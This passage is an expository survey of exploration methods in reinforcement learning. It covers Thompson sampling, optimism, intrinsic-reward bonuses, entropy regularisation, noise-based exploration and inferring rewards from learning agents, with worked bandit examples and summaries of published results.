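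In games an agent usually can't return to the same state and try again, so Nishimori and colleagues used a learned estimate of each action's value in place of real retries. They built this into PPO, a standard training algorithm, and replaced M with an adjustable number m that can be fractional. On four simplified Atari games, with ten random seeds, the new version worked best with m between 1.2 and 1.4. It beat PPO variants with an explicit exploration bonus.

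On Craftax, a larger survival game, the new objective reached 11.87% of the maximum reward with m = 1.2, averaged over five seeds. The best version of PPO with a bonus for random choice reached 11.85%, and PPO without the bonus reached 9.31%. The new objective only matched the usual bonus on this game, and it did worse with m = 1.4, reaching 10.79%.

It is less clear that the agents in these games explored because information was valuable. Nishimori and colleagues observe that the agents' behaviour looked more like random variation than planned information-gathering. Their method can produce such variation even when rewards are fixed and there is nothing left to learn, because setting m above 1 slows the policy's approach to the best action. *Retry Policy Gradients in Continuous Action Spaces* (2026) follows up on this work and acknowledges that the evidence for this kind of exploration had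 come mainly from a toy bandit with fixed rewards.

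## Exploration methods that act on a guess about rewards

Exact Bayes-optimal planning is usually infeasible, so practical agents explore by simpler rules. Under most of these rules, the agent guesses what the world is like, or alters the reward, and takes the action that would be best if the guess were right. This action maximises a conjectured objective, even though the agent's own best estimate may be that another action would give more immediate reward.

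### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling, also called posterior sampling, dates from 1933. In each round of a bandit problem, the agent does three things:

1. It draws one hypothesis about the rewards at random, according to its posterior probabilities.
2. It takes the action that would be best if that hypothesis were true.
3. It updates its beliefs using the reward it receives.

The agent therefore picks each action with the probability that the action is the best one, as *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling* (Russo and Van Roy, 2013) describes. In round one of the ten-round example, it draws the hypothesis that U gives a reward of 1, and so tries U, with probability 0.3. Otherwise it takes K, learns nothing and draws again in the next round with the same odds. By the end of round ten, it has a 97% chance of having tried U.

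When this agent tries U, the action maximises reward under the hypothesis it drew, even though the agent still assigns a 70% probability to U giving no reward.

Russo and Van Roy prove that, with |A| actions and T rounds, the expected regret, averaged over the prior, grows no faster than √(|A| T log T). Playing four times as many rounds roughly doubles this bound. They also bound the regret when the prior is wrong. If the prior gives every possible world at least a tenth of the probability it should have, the agent's expected regret is at most ten times what the agent would predict from its beliefs. There is no such bound if the prior rules out the true world.

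Thompson sampling ignores how many rounds are left. An agent that hasn't tried U before round ten will still try it in that round with probability 0.3, even though it is too late to use the result. Thompson sampling also ignores actions that are useful only for what they reveal. Suppose the example had a third action, a test that gives a reward of 0.4 and shows which kind of U the agent faces. Running the test first and then taking the better of K and U gives 0.4 + 5.85 = 6.25 on average, more than the 6.15 from trying U directly. But K gives a higher reward than the test under both hypotheses, so a Thompson agent never runs the test.

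### Why the draw has to last a whole episode

In a problem with many steps, the agent has to keep acting on the same draw. *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue, 2023) shows this with a chain of states. At each state the agent can move right for a tiny negative reward, or leave the chain and get nothing. The last state gives a reward of either +1 or −1, and the agent assigns each a probability of one half.

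The only sensible plans are to leave immediately or to go all the way. An agent that draws one hypothesis per episode goes all the way half the time, so it reaches the last state after two episodes on average. An agent that draws again at every state has a 50% chance of leaving at each one. It can therefore move right a few times and then leave, which isn't the best plan under any hypothesis, even though each move is best under some hypothesis. If the chain takes ten moves, this agent needs 1,024 episodes on average to reach the last state.

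*A Bayesian Sampling Approach to Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Asmuth, Li and colleagues, 2012) calls the effect of redrawing too often "thrashing". Redrawing too rarely also reduces reward, because the agent doesn't use what it has learned. In the ten-round example, an agent that kept its first draw throughout would get 4.4 on average, less than the 5 from always taking K. Asmuth and colleagues cite Strens's (2000) advice to keep each draw for about as many steps as the agent needs to plan ahead when exploring.

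### Optimism

An optimistic agent acts as if the world were as favourable as the evidence allows. *Upper confidence bound* (UCB) algorithms estimate the highest average reward that is still statistically plausible for each action, and take the action with the highest estimate. A well-known version, UCB1, gives an arm that the agent has pulled n times in t rounds the score

average reward + √(2 ln t / n)

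After 100 rounds, an arm that averaged 0.6 over 90 pulls scores 0.92, and one that averaged 0.4 over 10 pulls scores 1.36. The agent pulls the second arm, which scores higher because it has been pulled less often. If that arm is good, the agent earns more, and if it isn't, the arm's score soon drops.

Russo and Van Roy connect optimistic exploration to Thompson sampling. Given the same history, the action Thompson sampling picks has the same probability distribution as the truly best action. Confidence bounds that limit an optimistic agent's regret therefore also limit the average regret of Thompson sampling, even though Thompson sampling never computes them.

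When there are many states, the agent has to be optimistic about whole plans. R-max, a 2002 algorithm, treats a state as unknown until the agent has visited it often enough and assumes that every unknown state gives the maximum reward. The agent therefore heads for unknown states whenever it can't do better elsewhere.

Asmuth and colleagues' algorithm, *best of sampled set* (BOSS), is less extreme. It draws several models from the posterior and merges them, so that the agent can assume whichever model is most favourable at each step of a plan. The agent follows the best plan in the merged model, and draws new models whenever it has tried an action in a given state a set number of times. With five draws in the ten-round example, the chance that at least one model gives U a reward of 1 is 83%, compared with 30% for a single draw.

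Asmuth and colleagues prove that, with high probability, BOSS acts almost optimally on all but a limited number of steps. If evidence narrows the posterior quickly enough, this number grows only polynomially with the number of states and actions. They assume that the true environment is drawn at random from the agent's prior.

The experiment with BOSS used a chain of five states. One action moves the agent forward and gives a reward of 10 at the end, and the other sends it back to the start for a reward of 2. The two outcomes are swapped 20% of the time. The optimal policy scores 3,677 over a thousand steps. When the agent knew that the chance of a swap was the same everywhere, BOSS scored 3,657. When it had to learn each state and action separately, BOSS scored 3,003, while an agent that took the best action according to its average model scored 3,078. The standard errors were 20 to 50,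 and the results show no benefit from optimism in the harder version.

Optimism can also lead an agent to make bad bets. Suppose U has only a 1% chance of paying 1, too low to justify a trial with ten rounds left, but the agent still counts this as plausible. It tries U, and its expected total drops from 5 to about 4.56. (Optimism also assumes that a disappointing trial does no lasting harm.)

### Bonuses for novelty, surprise and information

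Designers can instead leave the agent's beliefs alone and change its reward to

r(s, a) + λ b(s, a)

where b is a bonus, also called an *intrinsic reward*, and λ sets its weight. A novelty bonus is higher for things the agent has rarely seen. A surprise bonus is higher for observations that the agent thought unlikely, and an information bonus depends on how much an observation changes its beliefs. The agent's actions then maximise reward plus bonus, even if its designers care only about the reward.

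Suppose the agent in the ten-round example gets a bonus of 1/√(N + 1) for an action it has taken N times before, and has already taken K 100 times. U scores 0.3 + 1 = 1.3 and K scores 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6, so the agent tries U. If U gives no reward, its score falls to 0.71, which is still higher than K's, so the agent tries U again even though it learned everything about U from the first trial. U's score falls below K's only after the second trial. An information bonus would have fallen to zero after the first.

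### The alarm environment

*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) shows that the problem can be much worse than one wasted trial. It analyses an agent that maximises a bonus perfectly and has no other reward, so poor training can't explain any failures.

They compare policies by the evidence each one collects. Policy A explores at least as well as policy B if a fixed procedure can turn A's record of actions and observations into a realistic record for B. The procedure may use random numbers, but it must work in every possible world with no information about that world beyond A's record. It can be inexact as long as the error shrinks to zero as A's record grows. If A can reproduce B in this way but B can't reproduce A, B is *strictly dominated*.

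Their main example is a machine with an alarm that either rings once, after an unknown delay, or never rings. At startup the agent makes a permanent choice between two modes:

- **Inspection** reveals whether the alarm will ever ring. The display then stays off.
- **Play** doesn't reveal this, but keeps the display on. The display shows a digit that the agent controls with its buttons and a colour chosen by a fair coin flip.

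The agent already knows how the display works, so it learns nothing from the display. In both modes, the agent observes whether the alarm rings at each tick. It assigns probability 1/2 to the alarm never ringing, 1/4 to it ringing at the first tick, 1/8 to it ringing at the second, and so on.

Inspection strictly dominates play. A record from inspection mode contains the startup answer and everything the alarm did, and the procedure can fill in the display by flipping coins. The startup answer can't be determined from a play-mode record, because an alarm that has been silent so far may still ring later. If the agent inspects with probability s, the worst-case error in reproducing the answer is (1 − s)/2, however long the agent watches. If it never inspects, the error is 1/2, the same as guessing.

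Several well-known bonuses nevertheless make skipping inspection optimal:

| Bonus | What it rewards | Best policy in the alarm environment |
|---|---|---|
| Count-based | observations seen rarely so far | skip inspection, if the agent adds up the bonus over at least 64 steps |
| Surprise (two versions) | observations that were hard to predict | skip inspection, at every discount factor between 0 and 1 |
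| Empowerment | how much the agent's actions can influence a later observation | skip inspection, at every discount factor between 0 and 1 |
| Change in beliefs (four versions) | how far an observation moves the agent's beliefs about which world it is in | inspect, at every discount factor between 0 and 1 |

The count bonus favours play because the active display keeps producing varied observations, while nearly all observations after inspection are the same. Over 64 steps, an agent can earn a total bonus of at least 19.5 in play mode, but at most 16.6 in inspection mode.

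One surprise bonus is −log₂ q, where q is the probability the agent gave to what it observed. At startup, each mode produces one of four equally likely observations, so the agent earns 2 bits in either mode and gets no extra reward for learning about the alarm. After that, it earns one bit from the coin-flip colour at every display step in play mode and none in inspection mode. Viteri and colleagues note that Orseau and others had already found in 2013 that surprise bonuses attract agents to noise.

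Empowerment fails for another reason. While the display is on, the agent can always choose the next digit. This control is worth one bit each time the display updates, and inspection takes that control away.

Three other bonuses fail in separate small environments where one action reveals an unknown bit. The *maximum occupancy principle* rewards varied actions and outcomes. In its example, reading the bit leads to one outcome in any given world, while the uninformative action leads to either of two. The bonus is highest when all three outcomes are equally likely, so the best policy reads the bit only a third of the time. A bonus for visiting states evenly makes it optimal to jump to a random state and stay there. *Diversity Is All You Need*, a method that rewards an agent for learning distinguishable skills, has optimal policies that read the bit at most half the time.

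The bonuses for changes in beliefs succeed on the alarm, but the details matter. If q is the agent's probability of a given world before an observation and p is its probability afterwards, the four versions add up p log₂(p/q), (p − q)², (√p − √q)² or |p − q| over all worlds. Viteri and colleagues call them information, Brier, Hellinger and Absolute, respectively.

A second example separates them. There are four unknown bits. One option reveals all four at once, and the other reveals three of them one at a time and never reveals the fourth. Without discounting, the total bonuses are:

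| Bonus | All four bits at once | Three bits, one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Information | 4 | 3 |
| Brier | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Hellinger | 1.5 | 1.76 |
| Absolute | 1.88 | 3 |

The Hellinger and Absolute bonuses make the less informative option better for any discount factor of at least 0.9. With the information and Brier bonuses, the expected total depends only on the agent's initial and final beliefs. With the Hellinger and Absolute bonuses, it also depends on the path between them, so several small changes in belief can add up to a larger bonus than one large change.

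Information and Brier can't distinguish between policies in the alarm environment if the agent adds up either bonus forever without discounting. Every policy then earns the same total, because watching the alarm eventually removes almost all of the average uncertainty. But Viteri and colleagues prove that when there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent gives each a positive probability, a policy always has a higher undiscounted total than any policy it strictly dominates.

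They also construct a score that works for any set of worlds by directly measuring how well a policy's record can reproduce others, but no algorithm can compute this score in general. A simplified version led to lower errors than the Brier bonus in 18 of the 22 small sets of worlds tested, tied in two and did worse in two. However, they designed the presentation and controls after inspecting the cases, and an earlier benchmark had produced no wins over the Brier bonus.

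The alarm result depends heavily on judging policies by their worst case. After ten silent ticks, an agent that skipped inspection thinks the chance of a future alarm is only about 0.1%. On average it has lost very little, and the error of 1/2 comes from worlds it considers very unlikely. The four-bit example is more troubling because the agent remains completely unsure about the fourth bit forever. Viteri and colleagues say AI assistants contributed to the proofs, but the calculations for these two examples are short enough to check by hand.

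The results also concern bonuses on their own. An agent that gets a task reward as well might still inspect if knowing about the alarm helps with the task. The examples show that maximising a bonus called "exploration" can lead an agent to turn down free and permanent information.

### Entropy-regularised learning

Entropy-regularised learning, also known as maximum-entropy learning, adds a reward for randomness itself. The agent maximises

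E[ Σ r(sₜ, aₜ) + τ H(π(· | sₜ)) ]

where H is the *entropy* of the policy's action probabilities, −Σ π(a | s) log π(a | s), and τ sets how much randomness is worth. Entropy is highest when all actions are equally likely. With only one state, the best policy picks each action with probability proportional to exp(r(a)/τ).

This is optimal for reward plus randomness, but it isn't a response to uncertainty. With τ = 1, an agent that uses the expected rewards of 0.3 for U and 0.5 for the alternative has a 45% chance of trying U in the first round. After learning that U gives no reward, it still picks U 38% of the time. With τ = 0.1, these figures are 12% and 0.7%.

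Tarbouriech and colleagues also criticise entropy-regularised methods for leaving out the agent's uncertainty about its environment. In their chain environment, one such method, soft Q-learning, is equally likely to move right or leave at each state, so the number of episodes it needs to reach the end grows exponentially with the chain's length. Their method, VAPOR, sets optimism and randomness separately for each state and action according to how uncertain the agent is, and it reaches the end in the first episode.

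Eysenbach and Levine (2019), in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, ask what problem the randomness could solve. They argue that exploration is a poor explanation, since researchers often switch the randomness off when they test the trained policy. They propose instead that the problem is that the agent may not know the true reward.

They illustrate this with a cookie hidden in one of two jars. The agent keeps making attempts until it finds the cookie, using the same policy each time. If it opens the right jar with probability π, it needs 1/π attempts on average. The expected number of attempts is therefore

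Σ p(a) / π(a)

where p(a) is the agent's probability that the cookie is in jar a. The minimum is at π(a) ∝ √p(a). Suppose the left jar has an 80% chance of containing the cookie. The best fixed policy opens it two-thirds of the time and needs 1.8 attempts on average. Matching the probabilities, with 80% for the left jar, takes 2 attempts, and always opening the left jar may take forever.

An entropy-regularised agent with τ = 1 follows this policy if its reward for opening jar a is ½ log p(a). The policy is therefore optimal both for an objective that rewards randomness and for finding a hidden target in as few attempts as possible. For problems with several steps, Eysenbach and Levine prove that a suitable reward exists if some policy can produce the required probabilities for whole sequences of actions. They acknowledge that their proof doesn't provide a way to find it.

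The randomness is optimal here only because the agent can't change its policy after a failure. An agent that remembered which jar it had opened would try the left one, then the right one, and need 1.2 attempts on average.

Eysenbach and Levine also interpret the method as a game in which an opponent chooses the reward function after seeing the agent's policy. Randomness helps for the same reason as in rock-paper-scissors, where an opponent can exploit any fixed choice. *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (2021) extends this to any set of possible reward functions. For each set, there is a single reward function whose entropy-regularised policy does as well as possible in the worst case. But the proof constructs this reward function from the best worst-case policy, so finding it still requires solving the original problem.

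### What bonuses do in policy-gradient learning

*Policy-gradient* methods repeatedly adjust a policy's parameters in the direction that seems to increase its return. Designers often add entropy or novelty bonuses, saying that the agent needs to explore. In *Behind the Myth of Exploration in Policy Gradients*, Bolland, Lambrechts and Ernst (2024) attribute the benefit to the bonuses' effect on the optimisation, and distinguish two ways a bonus can help.

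An exploration bonus can remove *local optima*, which are policies that no small adjustment would improve even though better policies exist. In one example, a car starts in the shallower of two valleys and gets more reward the lower it is. The best policy drives to the deeper valley and has a return of 71.8, but learning can get stuck at a policy with a return of 62.2. Adding a bonus for visiting varied positions, with a weight of 0.1, leaves only one optimum, with a return of 71.7. If the weight is 1, the return at the optimum falls to 68.6 because the bonus distorts the goal. A bonus for random actions does worse, since only the largest of the three weights tested, 0.5, removes the local optimum, and the return is then 64.1.

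A bonus can also make the estimated direction of improvement more reliable. In a corridor of 15 tiles, the agent gets a reward only at the far end. It uses eight attempts of 100 steps each to estimate how to change its policy. If no attempt reaches the end, the estimate is zero and the policy doesn't change, however bad it is. This problem has no local optima to remove, but bonuses still help because they give the agent something to learn from before it first reaches the goal.

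Bolland and colleagues turn these effects into four tests:

- **Coherence:** the policy that is best with the bonus is nearly the best without it.
- **Pseudoconcavity:** there is only one optimum, with nowhere else for learning to get stuck.
- **Efficiency:** each update is likely to improve the combined objective.
- **Attraction:** even near the policy that is best for the bonus alone, updates are likely to improve the real return.

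Bolland and colleagues cite a theorem by Ng and others (1999) to argue that an exploration bonus can't remove local optima if it is guaranteed to preserve the best policy in every environment. Designers therefore have to suit the bonus to the problem or reduce its weight during training.

Bolland and colleagues could map every optimum because the valley policy has only two adjustable parameters and the corridor policy has one. For larger neural networks in mazes, they could check the tests only locally, during training. Even so, the examples show that a bonus can be useful without representing anything the agent is uncertain about, because it can temporarily change the objective in a way that makes a better policy easier to find.

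### Random noise and learning to allow for it

The simplest exploration method is *ε-greedy*. With probability 1 − ε the agent takes the action it currently rates highest, and with probability ε it picks an action uniformly at random. When actions are continuous, as with the forces in a robot's joints, designers usually add Gaussian noise to the chosen action instead.

The random step does not maximise anything the agent represents. The agent has no hypothesis or bonus under which that action is best, and it may already know that the action is bad. Designers may have a good reason to use the rule, but that reason applies to the rule, not to each step. Random exploration also has weaker guarantees. Asmuth and colleagues note that such methods are typically guaranteed only to reach optimal behaviour in the limit.

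With ε = 0.1, the agent in the ten-round example tries U with a probability of 5% in each round, so it has only a 40% chance of ever finding out what U pays. The methods give the following expected totals:

| Method | Chance of U in round one | Expected total |
|---|---|---|
| Always K | 0% | 5.00 |
| ε-greedy, ε = 0.1 | 5% | 5.17 |
| Entropy-regularised choice in each round, τ = 0.1 | 12% | 5.44 |
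| Count bonus, after 100 earlier uses of K | 100% | 5.80 |
| Thompson sampling | 30% | 5.82 |
| Optimism | 100% | 6.15 |

Optimism matches the Bayes-optimal total here because U is worth trying and one trial shows whether to keep choosing it. The ranking would change if U were less promising or there were fewer rounds.

An agent can at least take into account the randomness in its own actions. Suppose an agent has to walk along a cliff to reach a goal. The shortest path follows the edge and is optimal for an agent that never acts randomly. But if the agent picks one of four directions at random 10% of the time, it has a 2.5% chance per step of walking off the edge, or 22% over ten steps, so it would do better to walk further from the edge.

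Shani, Efroni and Mannor (2018), in *Exploration Conscious Reinforcement Learning Revisited*, study agents that learn the best policy given a fixed amount of noise. They treat the noise as part of the environment. If the agent acts randomly with probability α, they replace the reward for action a with

(1 − α) r(s, a) + α r̄(s)

where r̄(s) is the average reward of a random action in that state. They adjust the transition probabilities in the same way. The result is an ordinary Markov decision process, so ordinary algorithms can solve it, and its solution is the best policy for an agent that will sometimes act at random. The agent is therefore maximising a well-defined objective again, although the random steps themselves still serve no goal of its own.

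This policy can be worse than the one that is best without noise, but it is also less sensitive to errors in the agent's value estimates. Shani and colleagues prove that, compared with the noise-free optimum, the agent's loss while it acts with the noise is at most

αL / (1 − γ) + 2(1 − α)γδ / (1 − γ)

Here δ is the largest error in the value estimates, and L is the largest loss in return that a single random step can cause, assuming the agent acts optimally afterwards. Rearranging the formula shows that more noise lowers the bound only if L is less than 2γδ. Noise can therefore be tolerable when random steps reduce return only a little compared with the errors the agent already makes. This argument fails near a cliff, because L is large there.

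Reducing the noise after learning with ε-greedy exploration never makes the learned policy perform worse. With Gaussian noise it can, because a policy suited to a lot of noise may perform worse with less.

In tests on Atari games and simulated robots, the versions that allowed for noise beat the standard algorithms both during training and after the noise was switched off. Shani says in an online summary of the paper that the team chose games to suit the idea, such as Qbert, in which a random move can send the player over the edge. The results are therefore better evidence for tasks with such hazards than for tasks in general. An agent also has to learn where the hazards are before it can avoid them, and it still takes random steps while it learns.

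## Whether "reward maximisation" describes exploration

There is a quick argument that exploration never really departs from reward maximisation:

1. An action maximises reward if it is optimal under some objective.
2. For every action, there is an objective under which it is optimal.
3. Therefore, every exploratory action maximises reward.

The argument is valid and its second premise is true. But the first premise asks for so little that the conclusion says almost nothing.

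### Why the claim is trivial

If a reward function gives 0 for everything, every policy is optimal because none can do better than another. Ng and Russell encountered this in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), which identifies all the reward functions that make a given policy optimal. For example, in a single choice between K and U, picking U is optimal under every reward function that gives U at least as much as K, including a constant one.

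In a lecture on their method, Martin calls the problem ill-posed for this reason. He describes an early remedy, which is to prefer reward functions that make the best action much better than the second best. This rules out constant rewards, but not a reward function that gives 1 for picking U and 0 for anything else.

The same construction works for any behaviour, so the conclusion applies to accidents and greedy actions as much as to exploration. A robot that falls down the stairs maximises a reward function that rewards falling down the stairs. Even a random action is optimal if the reward function rewards whichever action the random-number generator selects.

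*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that the problem is worse if the agent may be irrational. The paper describes an agent by a reward function and a *planner*, which turns the reward function into behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. An agent that always picks K may like K's reward and choose well, or it may hate K's reward and choose as badly as possible. It may also have no preferences and a planner that picks K whatever the reward function.

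Preferring simple explanations does not exclude such empty ones. Any full explanation of an agent's behaviour contains enough information to generate that behaviour, and a short extra program can turn the behaviour into a reward function that rewards doing exactly that. The empty explanation is therefore never much longer than the shortest one available. Reversing the sign of both the planner and the reward function also adds very little length, so we can't even use simplicity to tell what an agent wants from the opposite.

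Armstrong and Mindermann assume an observer who already knows what the agent would do in every situation, so more observation wouldn't help. They conclude that the observer also needs assumptions about how the agent plans, which behaviour alone can't supply. They also conjecture that a sensible account of a human is longer than the empty ones, because it has to specify every bias in detail.

The designers of a simple artificial agent can get the missing assumptions by reading its program. For example, they know which reward function a Thompson-sampling agent uses and how it picks actions, because they wrote both.

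### What would make the description informative

Calling an action reward-maximising is informative if someone can state the objective before seeing the action, if the objective is simpler than a list of what the agent did, and if it predicts what the agent will do when conditions change.

Suppose an agent in the ten-round example tries U, gets nothing, and then takes K nine times. A reward function that rewards only this exact sequence fits the agent's behaviour perfectly, but nobody could have written it down beforehand, and it doesn't specify what the agent would have done if U had given a reward of 1.

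By contrast, the objective "maximise expected total reward, starting from a 30% belief that U pays 1" covers both outcomes and also predicts what the agent will do in games with different payoffs. If K paid 0.8, trying U first would give 8.04 on average and always taking K would give 8, so the agent should still try U. If K paid 0.9, the totals would be 8.67 and 9, so the agent should not try U. If an agent tried U in both games, this description of it would be wrong.

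An observer who knows how an agent chooses its actions can identify its reward function by seeing how it behaves under different conditions. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch showed this in 2021 for entropy-regularised agents, which get extra reward for randomness. Behaviour under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, determines the reward function up to an added constant, but behaviour in a single setting isn't enough.

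For example, an agent might often press a button that opens a door to food. The reward could come from pressing the button or from getting the food. With a discount factor of 0, only immediate reward counts, so the agent will favour the button only if pressing it is itself rewarded.

### Two tests on the ten-round example

One test is to give the agent only one more round when it hasn't yet tried U. It can't use anything it learns from that round, so only the immediate reward matters. Another is to tell the agent in advance that U's reward is 0, so it has nothing to learn by trying U. The table shows each method's chance of picking U in the next round, with the same settings as before.

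| Method | One round left, U untried | Told that U pays 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal | 0% | 0% |
| Thompson sampling | 30% | 0% |
| Optimism | 100% | 0% |
| ε-greedy, ε = 0.1 | 5% | 5% |
| Entropy-regularised, τ = 0.1 | 12% | 0.7% |
| Count bonus, after 100 uses of K | 100% | 100% |

With one round left, the Bayes-optimal agent takes K because its expected reward is 0.5, compared with 0.3 for U. This supports the claim that the agent tries U in longer games for the sake of later reward. Thompson sampling and optimism can still choose U in the last round, when there is no later reward to gain. Their expected rewards in that round are 0.44 and 0.3, so neither method maximises expected total reward on the agent's own beliefs. ε-greedy does better than both, with 0.49.

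We can still describe the agents as maximising a conjectured objective, since each makes the best choice under its guess about U. This description correctly predicts their behaviour in the last round, but an agent may consider its own guess unlikely.

The last-round test works only if the observer knows what the agent believes. A Bayes-optimal agent will try U in what looks to the observer like the last round if it expects at least two more rounds, or if it believes U has more than a 50% chance of yielding a reward of 1.

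Telling an agent what U pays shows whether it was trying U because it didn't know. If told that U pays 0, the Bayes-optimal, Thompson and optimistic agents all stop trying it, since no hypothesis they still consider possible makes it worthwhile. The ε-greedy agent still picks U 5% of the time, which lowers its expected reward over ten rounds by 0.25. If told that U pays 1, it would still pick K 5% of the time and lose the same amount.

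A reward for randomness with τ = 0.17 explains the ε-greedy agent's behaviour only after the agent knows that U pays 0. The objective then predicts exactly the agent's 5% rate of picking U. Before the agent learns what U pays, the objective predicts a rate of 24%, but the agent still picks U 5% of the time.

The agent with the count bonus also does not stop exploring immediately, because its bonus does not depend on what the agent knows. Some optimistic algorithms, such as UCB1, have the same flaw unless their designers build the new information into the confidence bounds. These agents maximise an objective that designers can state in advance, but that objective includes a bonus for trying actions even when there is nothing left to learn.

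### When an observer mistakes exploration for preference

*Inverse reinforcement learning* is the problem of inferring a reward function from behaviour. Most methods assume that the agent already knows what it wants and picks it, apart from occasional mistakes. This assumption fails when the agent is still exploring.

Suppose an observer sees an agent take K ten times. If the agent knew both payoffs, this is good evidence that K is better. If the agent was learning and had never tried U, the observer can infer only that it didn't expect a trial to be worthwhile. If the agent instead tries U once and then takes K nine times, the trial looks like a mistake under the usual assumption. An observer who knows that the agent is learning can infer that U paid 0, since the agent would otherwise have stayed with it.

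Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, measured how much it matters whether an observer accounts for the fact that an agent is still learning. They simulated learners facing four slot machines with unknown payout rates, and an observer who saw five choices but no payouts. They then compared the probability density that the observer gave to the true rates before and after seeing the choices. When the observer assumed that the learner already knew the rates, its estimates were worse than its starting guess for three of the five learning strategies. With the correct model of learning, its estimates improved on the starting guess for all five, although the improvement for Thompson sampling was tiny.

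They also studied a robot that tries to help the person. In each round, the person suggests a machine to the robot, which decides which one to use. Only the person sees the payout. A natural rule for the robot is to use the machine the person has suggested most often. This works well if the person knows what they want, but it can fail permanently if the person is a greedy learner.

Chan and colleagues prove this for a choice between one known and one unknown machine, as in the ten-round example. A greedy person suggests K, the robot uses K because it is the most frequent suggestion, and neither finds out what U pays. The robot can fix this by occasionally using each machine itself, less and less often over time. The person then sees the payouts and can make better suggestions. The average regret shrinks to zero as long as the person suggests the machine with the best record more often than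 any other.

In their main experiment, Chan and colleagues trained robots to help simulated people over 50 rounds. The table gives the change in total reward compared with no help.

| Person's strategy | Robot has the correct model of learning | Robot assumes the person knows the rates |
|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling | +0.60 | −0.19 |
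| Noisy optimism | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Gittins index | −0.71 | −1.50 |

The Gittins index is already close to optimal, so a robot could improve on it very little. Chan and colleagues attribute the small loss to the robot's imperfect training.

Win-stay, lose-shift gained the most, although it is a poor strategy on its own. It repeats a machine after a payout and switches to another at random after a failure, so it never settles on the best machine. But each suggestion shows the robot whether the last round paid, which is all the information the robot needs to explore efficiently. With the robot's help, the strategy's regret was 3.5, compared with 3.2 for the best unassisted strategy.

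A wrong model of learning can also do harm. Robots helped the ε-greedy learner only if they had trained with one, but robots trained that way also helped learners using the other three suboptimal strategies. All of the learners were simulated, so the experiment can't show which model of learning would suit a real person.

### What exploration reveals about reward

An observer who models the learning correctly can find out more from an exploring agent than from an expert. How long the explorer takes to give up on each slot machine reveals how bad that machine is, which the observer can't learn from an expert who always uses the best one.

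Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, turn this into a method. In one version, the learner uses *successive elimination*. It pulls all the remaining arms equally often and drops an arm once its average is clearly below the best. With T rounds in total and n pulls of each remaining arm, it drops an arm when the gap between the averages reaches

2 × √(2 ln T / n)

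The observer can't see the averages but can see when the learner drops an arm. In a game of 1,000 rounds, an arm dropped after 200 pulls is worse by about 0.53, and one dropped after 400 pulls by about 0.37.

Guo and colleagues prove that the error of this estimate shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n. An observer who saw every payout and averaged them would do only slightly better. They also prove that no method can improve on this rate in general, whatever algorithm the learner uses. When the learner pulls a bad arm more often, it therefore loses more reward and the observer gets a better estimate.

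A learner's pulls reveal the size of the gaps between the arms' average rewards only if its exploration responds to rewards. Suppose a learner pulls arms at random for a fixed number of rounds and then commits to the one with the best average. Its final choice shows which arm did best, but not by how much, because the random pulls would have been the same whatever the rewards. An estimate based only on each arm's total number of pulls can also stay wrong, however long the game lasts.

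The method also requires the observer to know the learner's algorithm. An observer who knows the type of algorithm but not its constants can still estimate the relative sizes of the gaps, for example that one arm is twice as far behind the best arm as another.

Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, try to recover the learner's beliefs instead of the true rewards, because those beliefs determine its choices. If many copies of a Thompson agent played the ten-round example, about 30% would try U in the first round. An observer could mistake this for a mild preference for U, but one who knew that the agents were using Thompson sampling could infer that they believe U has a 30% chance of being better.

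For larger problems, Petriconi and colleagues use a close relative of Thompson sampling that picks arm a with probability

q(a) = v((μ(a) − κ) / σ(a))

Here μ(a) is the learner's estimate of the arm's reward, σ(a) is its uncertainty, v is a known increasing function, and κ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the observer knows the learner's initial uncertainty and the amount of noise in the rewards, it can calculate σ(a) from the choices alone. It can then solve for the gap between any two estimates:

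μ(a) − μ(b) = σ(a) v⁻¹(q(a)) − σ(b) v⁻¹(q(b))

Suppose there are two arms, each with an uncertainty of 0.2, and v is the cumulative normal distribution. If the learner picks the first arm 84% of the time, it believes that arm is better by about 0.40. An observer who mistook 84% for 85% would change this estimate by only 0.02, but mistaking 99% for 99.9% would raise the estimate from 0.93 to 1.24. Once the learner has almost stopped exploring, very different beliefs produce nearly the same behaviour, so this method of estimating beliefs no longer works.

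The observer also has to estimate the probabilities, and a single choice reveals little about them. In simulations, Petriconi and colleagues had the learner update its beliefs only after every 500 to 2,000 choices, less often than most real learners do, so that the observer could count how often the learner picked each arm between updates.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) extends the idea to agents that move between states and improve their policies by small gradient steps. It assumes the observer sees every state and action and knows the size of the steps.

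All these methods avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's problem by assuming that the observer already knows roughly how the learner turns rewards into choices, and only has to infer the rewards or beliefs. If that assumption is wrong, the observer may confidently infer the wrong reward function, as the robots that misjudged an ε-greedy learner did.

### Whether a trained policy pursues reward

The agents in the ten-round example explicitly use payoffs and beliefs to choose, but a trained neural network may not. Although its training algorithm uses reward to adjust the network, this doesn't establish what the network pursues when it acts.

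REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, changes the policy's parameters θ after each action by

θ ← θ + αG ∇ log π(a | s)

where G is the return that followed and α is the step size. The gradient ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction that makes the action more likely, and the return sets how far to move in that direction. The policy itself need not receive or represent the return. Exploratory actions in such methods usually come from sampling the policy's own probabilities, so an unlikely action can occur without any plan behind it.

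According to an influential argument from 2022, trained policies do not, in general, pursue reward. Suppose a trainer presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the action, such as recognising rubbish and steering towards the bin. It strengthens a concern with the button only if that concern helped produce the action. On this account, reward is a tool for shaping a policy, and a reward function need not express how good each outcome is.

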